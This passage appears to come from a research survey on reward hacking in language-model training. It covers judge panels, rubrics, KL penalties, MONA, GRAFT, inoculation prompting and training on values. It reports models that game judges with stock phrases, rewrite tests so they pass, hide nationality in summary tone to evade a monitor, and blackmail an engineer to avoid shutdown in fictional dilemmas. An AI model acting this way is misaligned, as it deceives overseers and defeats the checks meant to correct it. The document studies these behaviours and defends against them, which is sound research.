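Kohli had the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A majority vote of equally accurate but independent judges would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member alone 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. People disagree on many of these items, but the panel was also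 worth only about two independent votes on a test of choosing the better of two answers.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model against a panel of judges, whereas nothing was optimising against Kohli's judges. They taught a small model to solve school mathematics problems by rewarding it according to how confidently a judge answered "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" When the judge was a copy of the model itself, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 percent. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions had filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer."

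Rentschler and Roberts then used four judges from different model families and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to "Yes". The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found similar templates that most of the judges accepted. This happened even though averaging logarithms gives little reward to an answer that one judge firmly rejects. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.001, the combined reward is the same as if all four had given about 0.18.

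Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse by showing the judge the correct answer on 1 percent of the problems, which helped more than the three extra judges did.

Some exploits don't look like tricks. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), language models that judged mathematics answers without special training were easy to exploit, and the hacks were ordinary wrong solutions. Different judges may well accept the same plausible mistakes. If so, a panel would help less against those mistakes than against an odd phrase that happens to get a high score from one model.

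### When every judge applies the same rubric

For open-ended work, developers increasingly give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used to compute the reward.

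At regular intervals they took the criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to its judge, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Judge in training | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. For instance, both often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. Combining the judges would probably help less than replacing the weak one with the strong one.

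A whole panel of judges can also miss flaws that its shared rubric doesn't penalise. After a model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the three judges on the panel preferred its answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something and little of it penalised errors or padding, so adding a fourth judge with the same rubric would not fix the problem.

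A second judge may be more useful if its scores are left out of the reward, as in Hochberg's divergence test. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check, grading the policy every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family.

For current models, these results suggest that a better judge and some true answers help more than a larger panel. It remains unclear how well the cautious rules would work with the strongest judges, because Rentschler and Roberts used small models and averaged the models' verdicts.

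### What caution costs

Rules that are hard to exploit also reject good work. Suppose an unusual but excellent answer gets scores of 12, 8 and 4 from the three models in the first example. Its mean of 8 beats the 6 for ordinary honest work, but its minimum is 4, compared with 5, and the variance rule gives it 2.7, compared with 5.7. Both cautious rules would train the policy to write the ordinary answer, because they treat disagreement among the models as a sign of exploitation, even though originality can also cause it.

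A rule that requires every judge to approve rejects more good answers as judges are added. If each of five judges wrongly rejects 5 percent of good answers, independently of the others, the rule rejects about 23 percent of them. A majority vote would reject only about 0.1 percent, but an exploit would then have to fool only three judges instead of five.

Even a majority vote can do harm when the judges tend to reject the same answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Lenient judges accepted many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter, until they accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers.

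One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. On new questions of this kind, the trained model refused to name 98 percent of the capitals it could name before training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it still named 94 percent of the refused capitals correctly. The problem was not visible in the overall accuracy and refusal rates, because equally strict random rejections produced similar figures.

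A majority vote of five judges did little better. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the trained models lost 85 to 95 percent of the category. Because the judges shared the same doubt, the models learned to avoid one kind of question almost entirely. Random false alarms would have been spread over all kinds of questions, much like the random errors of the simulated monitors, which gave a policy no pattern to exploit.

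Designers can partly avoid this problem by using disagreement to choose which outputs to audit, rather than to lower the reward. Auditors then look more closely at an unusual answer, which keeps its reward if it is good. The 2017 system that learned backflips from human choices similarly showed people the clips on which its predictions were most uncertain. But outputs that fool every judge produce no disagreement, so designers would also have to audit some outputs on which the judges agree.

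## Changing what training learns from a loophole

Designers can also accept that some bad work will still earn a high reward, and change what the model learns from it. They can limit how far training moves the model, or stop later results from reinforcing earlier actions. They can confine the effects of a hack to a removable part of the network, or try to stop a model that hacks from becoming generally dishonest. Some of these methods weaken the incentive to fool a judge, but all of them still rely on someone's judgement at some point.

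### Staying close to the starting model

The most common limit is the KL penalty, which already appeared alongside ensembles. Training maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model),

where β is the price of moving away. The hope is that the reward is fairly accurate for outputs like the starting model's own.

Suppose the designers of the coding agent use this penalty and no gaming test. The best policy then multiplies the starting probability of each strategy by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent worked honestly 97 percent of the time at the start. Under the best policy, it does so about 85 percent of the time with β at 0.2, 47 percent at 0.1 and 2 percent at 0.05. No value of β raises this above 97 percent, because honest work has the lowest score of the four strategies. The penalty also holds back a rare strategy that is actually better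 as much as it holds back an equally rare hack with the same score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail even when the policy stays very close to the starting model. The paper treats the proxy reward as true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows, and light-tailed otherwise. With heavy tails, a policy can behave like the starting model almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output whose proxy reward far exceeds its true value.

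For example, suppose a policy produces outputs overrated by more than t points with probability 10/t, which raises its average reward by about 10 or more. The divergence depends on how often the starting model produces such outputs:

| t | Share of such outputs in the new policy | Divergence if their starting probability is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Divergence if it is e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
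| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains its 10 points while barely diverging from the starting model, and 99.9 percent of its work is no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in such cases, the average reward can be arbitrarily high and the divergence arbitrarily small while the true value is no higher than the starting model's.

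With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but makes widely scattered errors on mediocre ones. Nearly all the highest-scoring outputs will then be mediocre ones whose errors raised their scores.

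Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both appeared light-tailed. They also searched for outputs with extreme scores. A policy that gave the highest-scoring output 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The heavy-tailed failure is therefore probably not what goes wrong with reward models like these. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues measured comes from errors that depend on the true value.

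Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce a new loophole. For example, a trading agent whose measured losses are capped has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a merely bad one that reaches the cap.

Neither the penalty nor stopping training early requires a gaming test. But designers have to choose how strong to make the penalty or when to stop, and they can only choose well if they can tell when the real quality of the work starts to fall.

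### Rewarding foresight instead of results

A KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, which has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make this objection and propose a different limit. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. With MONA, an action gets credit only for

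immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

In one experiment, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that must pass them. A judge checks that the tests are correct, but not that they are thorough. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to both thorough and trivial tests, and the program then passes 60 percent of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards when it credits the test-writing step, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.9 in both cases. In the actual experiment, ordinary training did produce trivial tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured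 reward, but its programs did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

Another experiment involved a hack that was hard for a monitor to detect. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, the model received no reward in the summary step for improving the later decision, and nationality had no effect on the decisions.

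MONA removes the incentive for hacks that need two or more steps, none of which is enough alone. It does nothing about one-step hacks, such as flattering the user or hard-coding the expected answers, so designers have to choose steps small enough to judge one at a time. It doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid longer hacks either, because the agent may happen to take the first step of one for other reasons.

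The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the loan task and used the result as approval, the hidden signals returned, because the frozen model responded to the tone of the summary. An overseer who consults a prediction market could have the same problem, because traders may notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without ever mentioning the trick.

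When approval is based on foresight, the agent cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people might be unable to evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested what happens when the overseer has to learn. The task is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 percent of episodes, while MONA led to no hacking and to the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent. However, the approval in that experiment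 was computed from a policy that already behaved as intended.

Heath replaced this approval with the difference between two classifiers' estimates, one of the chance of intended behaviour and the other of the chance of hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Training was also short, at 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Heath concludes that learned approval brings back the oversight problem in a different form, because the classifiers are proxies too.

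MONA makes the judge's task easier, since one step is usually easier to judge than a whole plan. But the agent can still game the judge, because it gains by winning approval for a bad step.

### Removing what the model learned from detected hacks

When a monitor's flags lower the reward, training favours hacks that the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the flags without changing the reward. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows:

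1. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on. Flagged work keeps its full reward.
3. Flagged attempts change only the forget adapter, by twice the usual amount. All other attempts change both adapters.
4. At the same time, the model trains on tasks that it cannot hack, with only the retain adapter on, so that it learns to work without the other.
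5. After training, they remove the forget adapter.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B, using puzzles in which the model must make a target number from a given set of numbers. The model returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can alter the test. The monitor catches only one of three kinds of hack: replacing the test with one that always passes.

| Training | Attempts with hacking of any kind |
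|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged work | About 26% |
| Two adapters, both updated on every attempt, one then removed | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before removing the forget adapter | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after removing it | 1.6% |

The model trained with the penalty stopped using the hack the monitor could catch and learned to delete a rule from the test instead. After GRAFT, the model's solve rate on an unhackable version of the puzzles was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

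Removing the forget adapter can also prevent hacks that the monitor missed. The reason is less obvious, because those hacks earn full reward and change both adapters. Ward and colleagues suggest three explanations. First, a model that already earns full reward from a detected hack has little to gain from trying another kind, and in the puzzle experiment the model never took up the undetected kinds. Second, the forget adapter may already make similar hacks likely, leaving the retain adapter less to learn. Third, the forget adapter may absorb most of each update because it already contains the relevant features. They have only limited evidence for the last two.

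In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts of coding work. Half of the transcripts contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labeled. When a prompt then asked for hacks, the GRAFT model produced none on 99 tasks, while Qwen3-32B without this training and a version trained only on the honest transcripts each hacked on about 30 percent. This was a demanding test, though a developer may not want a model that ignores such a request. Without that prompt, most methods hacked rarely and the comparison was unclear. Each method had only one training run.

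GRAFT can fail if the model hacks on every attempt, because it then never produces honest work for training to reinforce. Some useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. If the detected hacks have little in common with the missed ones, removing what the model learned from the detected hacks may leave the missed ones in place. For the coding agent, knowing how to rewrite tests might have nothing to do with the unforeseen shortcut.

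The monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments were simple rules with fixed blind spots, and Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary of the same work, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) say their evidence is limited to small models and simple monitors. It is not yet known how GRAFT works with a language model as the monitor.

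Of the methods here, GRAFT comes closest to avoiding the problem, because a hack earns the same reward whether or not the monitor flags it. But it still needs a monitor that recognises a useful sample of hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version that used no labelled hacks and suppressed only about 63 percent of hacking.

### Permitting the hack during training

If developers add "do not exploit loopholes" to a prompt but leave the scoring unchanged, training rewards the model for disobeying whenever it uses a hack. It may then learn to break rules in general, not just to alter tests. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) linked reward hacking learned in training to wider misconduct, including deception and sabotage of safety research.

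They also studied inoculation prompting, a remedy in which the training prompt tells the model that hacking is allowed. The developers remove this permission afterwards. The model still hacks during training, but because the prompt allows it, the model is less likely to generalise from hacking to other misconduct. Anthropic has used the method to train its own models.

Inoculation prompting can also reduce hacking itself. In Ward and colleagues' puzzles, it reduced hacking but did not eliminate it when every puzzle allowed a hack. When only half of the puzzles did, it worked about as well as GRAFT. But training still rewards hacks, so the method does not by itself teach a model to do honest work.

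Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the misconduct may also be hidden instead of gone. They trained models on examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code and obvious lies, under prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models then behaved well on standard tests, but misconduct returned when a system prompt resembled the one used in training, even if it was harmless or had the opposite meaning. A later instruction forbidding hacks could therefore trigger the behaviour if its form was similar enough.

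The effect was weaker but still present when the examples came from the model being trained or included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues expect real reinforcement learning to resemble these milder cases. Their experiments used supervised training on fixed examples, so they do not show how often inoculation fails when a model learns to hack through reinforcement learning.

They saw a similar effect after training GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 25 percent when a system prompt asked for the answer in a code template.

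Inoculation prompting doesn't require a test for gaming in the reward, so the model has no such test to evade. But developers still have to check whether the misconduct is gone, and they will miss any that remains if their test lacks the cue that triggers it.

### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Another approach is to teach the model why some behaviour is wrong, in the hope that it will also avoid misbehaving in situations that nobody foresaw. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and compared how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

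| Additional training data | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

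In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, so the examples look very different from the test. The model trained on this data also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score without reducing misalignment in the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

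Another indirect approach was to train the model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one set of experiments. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

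This approach moves much of the judgement into the training data. Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, and without that step the model misbehaved in 19 percent of cases instead of about 1 percent. The result therefore depends on what the constitution includes and how well Claude interprets it. If Claude makes a mistake while rewriting the advice, the next model could learn it.

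How far such lessons carry over is still uncertain. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice data may be an exception, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

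They do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Training on principles might make the coding agent less likely to try rewriting the tests. But like an instruction in the prompt, this would only delay the problem if rewriting still scored higher than honest work.
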